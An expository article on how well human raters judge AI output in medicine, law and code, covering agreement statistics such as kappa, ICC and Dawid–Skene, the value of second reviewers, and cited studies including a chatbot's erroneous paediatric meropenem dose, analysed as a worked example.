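# How well people judge AI output in medicine, law, code and other technical fields, and what a second review adds

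## Who rates AI output and how rating quality is measured

Human evaluation of AI output means asking people to judge what an AI system produces, such as a medical answer, a legal analysis, a program or a mathematical proof. A person who scores, ranks or approves the output is a rater. If the rater's decision can stop or change the output before anyone uses it, the rater is also a reviewer. Developers, researchers and regulators rely heavily on these judgments and often test automated checks against them. But raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so some outputs get a second review from another person, a panel or a program.

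### One dosing answer, three readers

In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of six chatbots three dosing questions in mid-2025. One question was about a 10 kg two-year-old who needed the antibiotic meropenem while on a kidney-replacement machine with a high filtration rate. In one run, Anthropic's Claude recommended a continuous infusion of 320–400 mg a day and said this was 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour.

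That answer contains two errors. For a 10 kg child, 320–400 mg a day is 1.3–1.7 mg per kilogram per hour. The answer gives 13–17, which is the hourly amount for the whole child, so its rate is ten times too high. The daily dose is also too low, at 32–40 mg per kilogram when the consensus in the literature is 80–120. A nurse who set the pump by the stated rate would give roughly three to four times the consensus dose, and one who went by the daily total would give at most half of it.

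Suppose three people read this answer. A crowdworker, who does small paid rating tasks online, could find the first error with a calculator but could not detect the second. A general practitioner would recognise the drug and could look up a normal dose for a child, but most have no experience of working out how much meropenem the machine removes and how much the child's own kidneys still remove. A paediatric kidney specialist can judge the dose but might skip the arithmetic if in a hurry, and Hambrick and colleagues warn that equations look convincing to a quick reader. Specialists can also be poor judges of whether a layperson could follow the instructions. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, makes this point in the Hindustan Times about public-service chatbots, writing that an official knows whether the answer quotes a rule correctly, while a citizen knows whether the steps are possible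 to follow.

A "specialist" has to be someone who trained and practises in the field of the particular output. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism across 41 scenarios. One of them, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 scenarios as "comparable" instead of choosing, and most of those were outside gastroenterology. The gastroenterologist was not a specialist in those other fields and seems to have recognised this.

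### What ratings are for

Developers use ratings to train models by turning them into a reward that makes the kinds of answer raters prefer more likely. The model can then pick up any habit the raters share, such as favoring confidently stated equations.

Researchers use ratings to compare models. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to patients' questions about their hospital stays, and three medical students judged each one. Hospitals, law firms and software teams use ratings to approve a single output before it reaches a patient, a court or a live system.

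Raters need to be more accurate to approve individual answers than to compare systems. When Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only one student's judgment per answer, the ranking of the 28 systems on whether they answered the question barely changed. Its rank correlation with a ranking from all three students was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Individual errors mostly cancel out over a hundred cases per system, but that averaging doesn't help a patient whose answer a reviewer wrongly approves.

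Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people had judged long AI-written texts. Of the papers that described their raters, half used people whom their authors called domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the authors themselves. Of all 284 papers, 29% gave no demographic information about the raters.

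### Three rating formats

A rater can give a **score**, such as 1 for very poor to 5 for very good. Scores are quick to collect and easy to average, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. A **pairwise preference** avoids that problem because the rater only has to say which of two answers is better. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that raters often agree more in this format, since the task is simpler. But the better of two answers may still be dangerous. *ResearchQA* (2025), which asked experts to compare scholarly answers, addressed this by adding a "both bad" option.

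The remaining format is the **rubric**, a list of criteria fixed in advance, where the rater marks each item as met or not met. An item for the meropenem case might read "states a daily dose between 80 and 120 mg per kilogram". Rubrics leave a record of why an answer passed or failed, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts transparency and consistency among their strengths. It also lists a weakness, the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences how they mark the separate items. Omissions from the list are probably a worse problem. In Tallam's example, a chatbot explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline, and a rubric that only checks the stated facts would pass the answer.

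How consistent raters appear depends on what they are asked. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three physicians judge answers by ChatGPT and by doctors to 70 real questions about drugs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level, the physicians reached 0.94 on which answer was better and 0.79 on a five-point quality score, but only 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error, which a reviewer has to settle before approving the answer.

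### Forms of secondary review

Secondary review is any check that follows a first judgment. The simplest form is a second reader who works independently of the first. *AskGLP1* (2026) used this design to test an AI agent that answers questions about what patients write online about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Two of the agent's own developers rated each answer, and each answer then received a consensus verdict. When scored by one rater instead of by consensus, the agent gave between 62 and 69 answers without a major error, out of 76, while the better of two rival systems gave between 27 and 36. A single rater would have been enough to identify the best system, but not to measure its accuracy precisely.

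With three or more raters, a majority vote can decide, but there isn't always a majority. When Soni and Demner-Fushman's students judged whether answers addressed the patient's question, they chose three different labels for about 6% of the answers. The method of combining votes can also change the results substantially. By majority vote, 3.6% of the answers contradicted the patient's medical record. The figure was 14% when the same judgments were combined using a statistical method that weights votes by each rater's estimated reliability.

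In adjudication, raters settle a disagreement by discussing it or by bringing in another, usually senior, rater. Members of an expert panel may also discuss their ratings, or they may never confer. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, ten anaesthesiologists scored answers about sedation separately and the researchers took the mean. A statement that "experts agreed" could therefore refer to either kind of panel. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that in consensus scoring the more experienced rater may sway the less experienced one, making the result closer to one person's opinion.

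Programs can do the second check too. An automated test runs AI-written code on inputs whose correct results are known, and a proof checker verifies a formal proof step by step. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed or trained to score another model's output.

Many ratings get no second check. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), fifteen physicians judged the chatbots' answers, but only one physician reviewed each question because the team lacked the capacity for more. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read described any way of resolving disagreements. Majority vote was the most common method, ahead of averaging and consensus discussion.

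### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently raters give the same verdict on the same output. Validity is whether the verdict measures what it should, such as medical correctness. Verdicts can be reliable without being valid. Suppose five general practitioners read the meropenem answer and all approve the low dose, applying the familiar rule that patients with failing kidneys need smaller doses. They agree perfectly, but the dose is too low because the machine is clearing the drug from the child's blood. A sixth doctor with the same training would add nothing, so the gain from extra raters depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

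Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) give a real example of the gap in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*. They designed a quality score for chatbot answers about drug doses in elderly patients. Raters who applied it agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.97, on a measure explained below), so they left the scoring to a single pharmacist. The score's correlation with the median rating of an expert panel was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The scoring was therefore highly repeatable, but there was only weak evidence that it matched the experts' view of quality.

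Reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake. In Tallam's example, one reviewer passes a chatbot's answer because the eligibility rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen would miss the deadline. They are judging by different criteria, so a vote would not resolve the difference.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it makes raters look more reliable than they are when they would often match by chance. Two raters who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads the outputs.

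Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater accepts, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level, and negative for anything worse. Suppose two reviewers agree on 88 of 100 answers. The result depends on how many answers each of them accepts:

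| | Each accepts 90 | Each accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 84 | 44 |
| Only the first accepts | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second accepts | 6 | 6 |
| Both reject | 4 | 44 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76 |

Kappa falls when nearly all the outputs are good, even if reviewers agree just as often. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report an extreme case in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, but their kappa was 0.04 because nearly every trial had randomised individuals. The same effect occurs in ratings of AI output. Soni and Demner-Fushman's students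 agreed 78% of the time on whether an answer used the medical record properly, but most labels were "yes" and their kappa was 0.24.

Zec and colleagues conclude that researchers might always prefer AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and stays close to the raw percentage agreement. In the example above, AC1 is 0.85 for the first pair of reviewers and 0.76 for the second, the reverse of their order by kappa. That ranking seems wrong for reviewers whose job is to stop bad answers. When one reviewer in the first pair rejects an answer, the other also rejects it only 4 times in 10, compared with 44 times in 50 for the second pair. The first pair's low kappa reflects this weakness, which their high percentage agreement hides. It is safest to report both kappa and percentage agreement, along with how often each reviewer accepts answers. Geijer and colleagues add that kappas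 from different studies can't be compared reliably because the mix of outputs differs.

Two other measures cover cases that Cohen's kappa does not. Krippendorff's alpha, which Krichevsky and colleagues used, compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, for graded scales (where a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5) and for data with missing ratings. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores and measures the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the raters.

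An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of several raters' average, and the two can differ widely. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports ICCs from 0.75 to 0.94 for five experts and calls their scoring highly reliable, but those figures are for the average of all five. The standard conversion gives a single expert an ICC of about 0.37 for instructions on taking the medicine, the item with the lowest ICC. The single-expert figure is the relevant one when only one such expert will approve those instructions.

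### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

None of these measures shows how many wrong answers reviewers miss, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. Both are necessary because a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

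Percent agreement and kappa in the first column of the table would be the same whether the reviewers caught every wrong answer or none. If the only wrong answers are the four that both reviewers rejected, each reviewer catches all of them and wrongly flags 6 of the 96 sound ones. If the wrong answers are instead ten of the 84 that both accepted, each reviewer catches none and wrongly flags 10 of the 90 sound ones.

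Researchers can get known answers by planting errors, running software tests, or asking experts for a reference answer, which the researchers then treat as correct for scoring. Experts do not always supply a single answer. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians judged how urgently the people in 112 short case descriptions needed care. The researchers classed 62 cases as clear and 48 as edge cases, and accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels for each edge case.

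A reference answer can also be wrong or open to dispute. Hambrick and colleagues reviewed the literature separately, then discussed each case as a group to settle on their reference answers. They also compared the chatbots with LexiComp, a drug reference that many hospitals use. Claude's recommendations matched the group's consensus 69% of the time and matched LexiComp's 28% of the time. Where the two sources differ, flagging the LexiComp dose as an error counts as correct if the group's consensus is the reference answer, but as a false alarm if LexiComp is.

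## What a second reviewer can add in theory

A second reviewer helps if they are good enough at the task and make different mistakes from the first. Simple probability models show how much each condition matters.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about juries that applies to any yes-or-no question with a correct answer, such as whether a drug dose is safe. Suppose each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, $p$ is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then a larger group with an odd number of voters is more likely to reach the right majority verdict, and a very large group is almost certain to.

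With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 + 0.441). With five such raters the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven it is right 92.2% of the time. The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority vote of eleven only 24.7%.

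A panel of non-specialists will therefore beat its average member only on questions that non-specialists usually get right. Their overall accuracy is a poor guide to which questions those are, because when most outputs are sound, raters can score well while missing most errors. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, and each non-specialist has a 40% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Each is right 89.5% of the time. A majority vote of three raises that to 92.9% by clearing more sound outputs, but the catch rate falls from 40% to 35.2%, so the panel lets more errors through than one rater would.

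Independence is also hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that secret voting doesn't provide it, since people who never speak to each other may still share evidence, concepts and methods. The entry also describes a dilemma in repairing the theorem. If the model accounts for everything the voters share, their votes become independent, but in some misleading cases each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right.

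For example, suppose non-specialists judge 80% of answers with 90% accuracy and the other 20%, which are misleading, with 30% accuracy. One non-specialist is right 78% of the time. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three would be right 87.6% of the time. But because reviewers tend to be wrong about the same misleading answers, three are right only 82.1% of the time, and five 82.6%. Beyond five, accuracy falls slowly towards 80%, because a large panel gets nearly all the ordinary answers right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

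### Averaged scores

Many panels average their scores instead of voting. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliable the average will be. If the raters' errors are unrelated, averaging $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$ and leaves the real differences between outputs alone. With $\rho$ as the ICC of a single rater, the ICC of the average is

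$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.109 for a single rheumatologist's rating. For the mean of all five rheumatologists' ratings, the formula gives 0.545 / 1.436, or about 0.38, close to the reported 0.379. Reaching an ICC of 0.8 would take 33 rheumatologists, but seven would be enough if a single rater's ICC were 0.37. It may therefore be cheaper to write a clearer rubric than to recruit more doctors.

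The "real differences" in this formula are whatever differences the raters' scores have in common. If every rater gives confident answers an extra point, the formula counts that point as a real difference between confident and hesitant answers. Adding raters would bring the ICC close to 1 without reducing this bias.

### Two reviewers and 1,000 outputs

Even when reviewers score outputs, someone has to approve or reject each one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and each reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs but also rejects 10% of the sound ones. A single reviewer would miss 40 errors and reject 90 of the 900 sound outputs.

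With a second reviewer, either person can reject an output. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an error with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so 16 errors get through. But both accept a sound output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they wrongly reject 171 sound outputs.

If the reviewers' misses correlate, the probability that both miss an error is $m^2 + r\,m(1-m)$, where $m$ is each reviewer's miss rate and $r$ is the correlation. With $m = 0.4$ and $r = 0.5$, that is 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28, so 28 of every 100 errors get through. The table assumes the same correlation for false alarms.

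| Review rule | Errors that get through, of 100 | Sound outputs rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 90 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can reject | 16 | 171 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must reject | 64 | 9 |
| Two reviewers with correlation 0.5, either can reject | 28 | about 130 |

The independent second reviewer stops 24 more errors but also wrongly rejects 81 more correct outputs. That is probably worthwhile for drug doses, but it may not be for code suggestions that a test suite will check anyway. The correlated reviewer stops only 12 more errors and takes just as long to read the outputs. If an output is stopped only when both reviewers reject it, more errors get through than with a single reviewer.

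Reviewers can reach a correlation of 0.5 without any contact, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are obvious, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching any one of them. The other 50 are subtle, and the chance is 25%. Each reviewer still catches 60 errors on average, but two together miss 28, nearly all of them subtle. A third reviewer of the same kind would bring that down to 21, compared with 6 if all three were fully independent.

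### Errors that adjudication never reaches

Letting either reviewer reject an output produces many false alarms, so a team might send only the disagreements to an adjudicator. In the independent case, the two reviewers disagree on 210 outputs, of which 48 are wrong and 162 are sound. A perfect adjudicator would settle all of these correctly. That would still leave 9 sound outputs that both reviewers rejected and 16 errors that both approved, because the adjudicator doesn't see outputs on which the reviewers agree.

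An imperfect adjudicator does much worse. One with the same 60% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate as the reviewers, who makes mistakes independently of them, stops about 29 of the 48 disputed errors. In total, about 35 errors get through, compared with 40 for a single reviewer. Most of the benefit is in wrongful rejections, which fall from 90 to 25.

Correlated errors make this problem larger and harder to notice. At a correlation of 0.5, the reviewers disagree on only 105 outputs, so their percent agreement rises from 79% to about 90%, and a team that monitored only agreement would think its reviewers had improved. But the number of errors that never reach the adjudicator increases from 16 to 28.

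Medical testing has the same problem under the name "discrepant resolution". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211. Some investigators would retest the 9 patients on whom the tests disagreed and correct the older test's results accordingly. That raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% but leaves the 7 shared errors in place. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise apparent agreement.

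Its remedy is to apply the best available method to at least some of the cases where the two tests agree. The same remedy would work for AI output, though the sample may need to be large. In the independent case above, both reviewers approve 745 outputs, including the 16 errors. A perfect check of 100 of these, picked at random, would find about two errors on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none.

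### Estimating error rates without a reference answer

All of this arithmetic assumes that the catch rates and false-alarm rates are known, but in practice there is often no reference answer from which to calculate them. Dawid and Skene (1979), who were working on patient records, showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate these rates from the raters' verdicts alone.

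It may seem odd that this is possible at all. The simplest case, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls the one-coin model, shows why it is. Each rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, whether the output is sound or wrong. If errors are independent, the rate $a_{ij}$ at which raters $i$ and $j$ agree satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

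With three raters, there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of outputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then $(2p_A - 1)^2$ is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. A second solution, in which A, B and C are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, fits the votes equally well. Choosing the first solution means assuming that the raters mostly do better than chance.

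The full Dawid–Skene method lets a rater's catch rate and false-alarm rate differ. It usually has to find them by repeated approximation:

1. Give each output a starting probability of being wrong, for instance the share of raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to calculate each rater's catch rate and false-alarm rate, along with the overall share of wrong outputs.
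3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is wrong, giving more weight to raters with better rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

With more than two possible labels, each rater gets a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often they give each label for each true answer. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", although it can settle on the wrong rates if the starting values are bad.

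Step 3 uses Bayes' rule, which can overturn a majority. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong. Rater A has a 90% catch rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, while B and C each have 60% and 30%. A flags an output and the other two pass it. The odds that it is wrong are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.02} \times \frac{0.4}{0.7} \times \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 1.63$$

which is a probability of 62%. A majority vote would have approved the output. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that choosing the most probable label in this way is optimal if the error rates are known. Researchers use the model on specialists too. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists rating teeth, to estimate how accurate each one is and what kinds of mistake they make.

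The method depends on the raters' errors being independent once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption, and describes the model as a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful. But when the assumption fails, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose B and C had the same training and always give the same verdict, which is right 75% of the time, while A is independent of them and right 90% of the time. A then agrees with each of them on 70% of outputs, while B and C always agree with each other. From these figures, the one-coin equations estimate that B and C are right 100% of the time and that A, the best rater, is right only 70% of the time, because B and C's agreement is counted as evidence of accuracy.

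A second assumption is that a rater's behaviour is constant. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that, under this assumption, an output can affect a rater's answer only through its true label. Errors in the same category must then be equally easy to spot, but real outputs surely contain both subtle errors and obvious ones. A modest number of outputs with trustworthy reference answers would expose a failure of either assumption. With 40 of them, B and C would get about ten wrong, which would contradict an estimate of 100% accuracy.

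### How many raters for each output

A team with a fixed budget also has to choose between rating more outputs and using more raters per output. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings from several collections: social media comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES), texts rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries (D3code), and tweets about jobs. From these distributions they generated ratings by a simulated pool of people and answers by two simulated AI models. One model matched the people's distribution and the other was a slightly distorted copy, so the first was better by construction. They then checked whether a significance test would detect that difference, with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and from 1 to 500 raters per item.

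The best split depended mainly on the metric used to score the models. For one of the distortion levels tested, the table gives the smallest budget that was enough to detect the difference and the number of raters per item that worked best within that budget. Accuracy means matching the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the model's whole spread of answers with the raters' spread.

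| Ratings data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That applies to measures like total variation. For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets, and the money was better spent on more items. The exception was a question about job changes with twelve possible labels, where a few raters may not be enough to identify the most common answer.

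Using so many raters per item also leaves very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item covers a single tweet. That can be enough to distinguish two artificial models that differ in the same way on every item. It would be a poor test of a medical chatbot, which might give excellent advice on blood pressure and dangerous advice on children's doses.

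These budgets may also be too low. The simulation generated each item's ratings separately, but a harsh rater is harsh on every item they see, so errors are correlated across items as well as between raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping the same raters together across a batch of items. On the toxicity data, the budget needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

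No one has yet confirmed the original simulation's recommendations on newly collected ratings. Pandita and colleagues say that doing so would have cost more than their laboratory could afford. A bigger obstacle to using the ten-rater figure in medicine, law or code is that the data concern toxicity, safety, offensiveness and job tweets. Reasonable people differ on most of those subjects, and their range of opinion is part of what a developer wants to measure. In the simulation, an ideal model is therefore one that answers as the raters do. By that standard, a chatbot that repeated a dosing mistake common among doctors would also be ideal, however many doctors rated each answer.

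## How far experts agree with one another

Most studies of qualified raters have no reference answer, so they can only measure how often the raters agree. Published figures range from almost no agreement to nearly complete agreement. Some of that variation comes from the raters, but much of it comes from which outputs were chosen and how the criteria were worded.

### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

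HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing chatbots. It comes with rubrics, with items such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care or asks for missing information. OpenAI also had physicians judge whether particular answers met particular items, to check automated grading against human judgment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, each of which pairs one AI answer with one rubric item. At least two physicians judged each case, and in 22.5% of cases they did not all agree.

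Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because the physicians marked items as met 77% of the time. Two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases. The physicians' Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in verdicts by source. The physician's identity accounts for 2.4% of it, because most physicians pass items at similar rates. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so screening out harsh or lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement here. The rubric item accounts for 15.8%, since some items are harder to meet than others. But hard items aren't necessarily disputed, because the item explains only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

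The remaining 81.8% is a residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas assign to the individual case. It includes more than noise in the physicians' verdicts, because their statistical model has a term for the physician and a term for the rubric item, but none for the AI answer. If every physician agrees that one answer meets an item and another fails it, the difference between the two answers still ends up in the residual.

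The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual is of this harmless kind. If two verdicts, coded as 0 and 1, differ on 22.5% of cases, the average variance within a case is half of 0.225, or about 0.11, which is 62% of the total variance of 0.18. General leniency accounts for about 2 of those 62 points, and disagreement about particular cases accounts for the other 60. The remaining 22 points of the residual are differences between answers that the physicians agree about.

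The data can't explain those 60 points, mainly because 94.1% of cases have exactly two raters. When two physicians disagree, there is no majority, and a case that divides the whole profession looks the same as one where a single physician made a mistake. Agreement is ambiguous too, because two randomly chosen physicians will agree half the time even on a case that splits the profession evenly. And no physician judged the same case twice, so we can't distinguish a physician's settled view from a verdict that would have been different the next day. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that day-to-day variation is large. They cite research in which pathologists who re-read borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

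Missing context or ambiguity in the question is the one cause of disagreement that stands out. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty was present. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. Where the only uncertainty was medical, because the evidence itself doesn't settle the question, they disagreed on 13.4%. Doctors apparently find it harder to agree on what to expect of a chatbot that hasn't been told, say, which other drugs the patient takes than on how an answer should handle an open medical question.

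Evaluators can act on this finding by writing the missing details into their test questions, but it doesn't prove that doing so would reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas did not add the context and have physicians judge the answers again. Conversations with missing context may also attract more contentious rubric items; items about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30%. The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain even with the details added.

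The researchers also tried to predict which cases would be disputed, which would let a hospital reserve second reviews for those cases. A model that used features such as answer length scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Models that used the full text did no better than chance.

### Why one medical study reports 0.11 and another 0.85

The five rheumatologists in Kremer and colleagues' study had a single-rater ICC of 0.109, the figure used earlier to illustrate averaging. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, report 0.852 for a task that looks very similar. In both studies, specialists scored chatbot answers to patients' questions on a five-point scale without knowing which system wrote them.

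| | Connective tissue diseases (Kremer and colleagues) | Complex lymphatic anomalies (Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Five rheumatologists | Three paediatric blood and cancer specialists |
| Material | 80 questions, four systems | 25 questions, seven systems |
| Qualities rated | Correctness, empathy and comprehensibility, plus a ranking | Accuracy only |
| Average scores | Correctness 1.23–1.98, where 1 is best | Accuracy 2.64–4.77, where 5 is best |
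| Single-rater ICC | 0.109 | 0.852 |

The tasks differ in ways that should affect agreement. Zhao and colleagues gave a written definition of accuracy as factual correctness, free of misinformation and consistent with current standards of care. The rheumatologists received no training in how to rate, and had to judge empathy as well as correctness. The three raters in the rare-disease study also co-wrote it and hold senior positions in the same small field, so they may share opinions that other doctors would dispute.

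The spread in the answers' quality probably matters more, because an ICC is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between answers. Suppose raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points in both studies. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the ICC is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.25), or 0.85. If nearly all the answers are good and their true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.175 points, the ICC is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.25), or 0.11. Equally accurate raters could therefore have produced both published figures.

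The two sets of answers fit this explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4 alongside six small open models, and each small model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points. In the rheumatology study, every system's average correctness score was close to the best possible, so there was little variation in quality for the raters to agree on.

The ICC can even be negative. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 21 AI-written research analyses on a seven-point scale. The ICC was −0.15, although their scores differed by only 0.67 points on average. The same effect in yes-or-no judgments is called the kappa paradox. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students judged whether each expected step of legal reasoning was present in GPT-5.4's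 answers. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.14 because the steps were nearly always present.

A low ICC among good answers is therefore much better evidence that one rater can't rank them than that the raters were careless. Yao and colleagues tested whether extra tools improved the analyses and measured a gain of 0.39 points, less than the typical gap between their two experts. Researchers who compare strong models will keep running into this problem, because the differences that raters have to detect shrink as the models improve.

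Raters can also rank outputs similarly but give them different scores. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters scored simulated hearing consultations. Their single-rating intraclass correlations (ICCs) were 0.53–0.57, while the correlations between pairs of raters ran from about 0.57 to 0.92, because some raters consistently gave higher scores than others. This hardly affects a comparison of two systems scored by the same people, but if a clinic approves every answer that scores at least 4, whether an average answer passes depends on who scores it.

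### A gap in a Thai grading rule

Legal experts disagreed about how to grade written answers long before AI produced any. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale that goes up to 18. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), blind reviewers' scores for one solution spread over 23.9 points out of 100.

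These figures measure the disagreement but don't explain it. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, traced it to a specific rule. They held a mock Thai bar exam with three essay questions on civil and commercial law. The candidates were 42 Thai law students and practitioners and eight LLMs, whose answers the researchers copied into the same booklets. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote the questions and model answers. Each then marked all 50 answers to one question, without knowing that any candidate was an AI.

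For five of the candidates, the other two examiners also marked the answers independently, so 15 answers have three scores each. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of these candidates and wrote three of the answers, while humans wrote the other twelve. The study is therefore better evidence about how experts grade legal essays in general than about how they grade AI-written ones.

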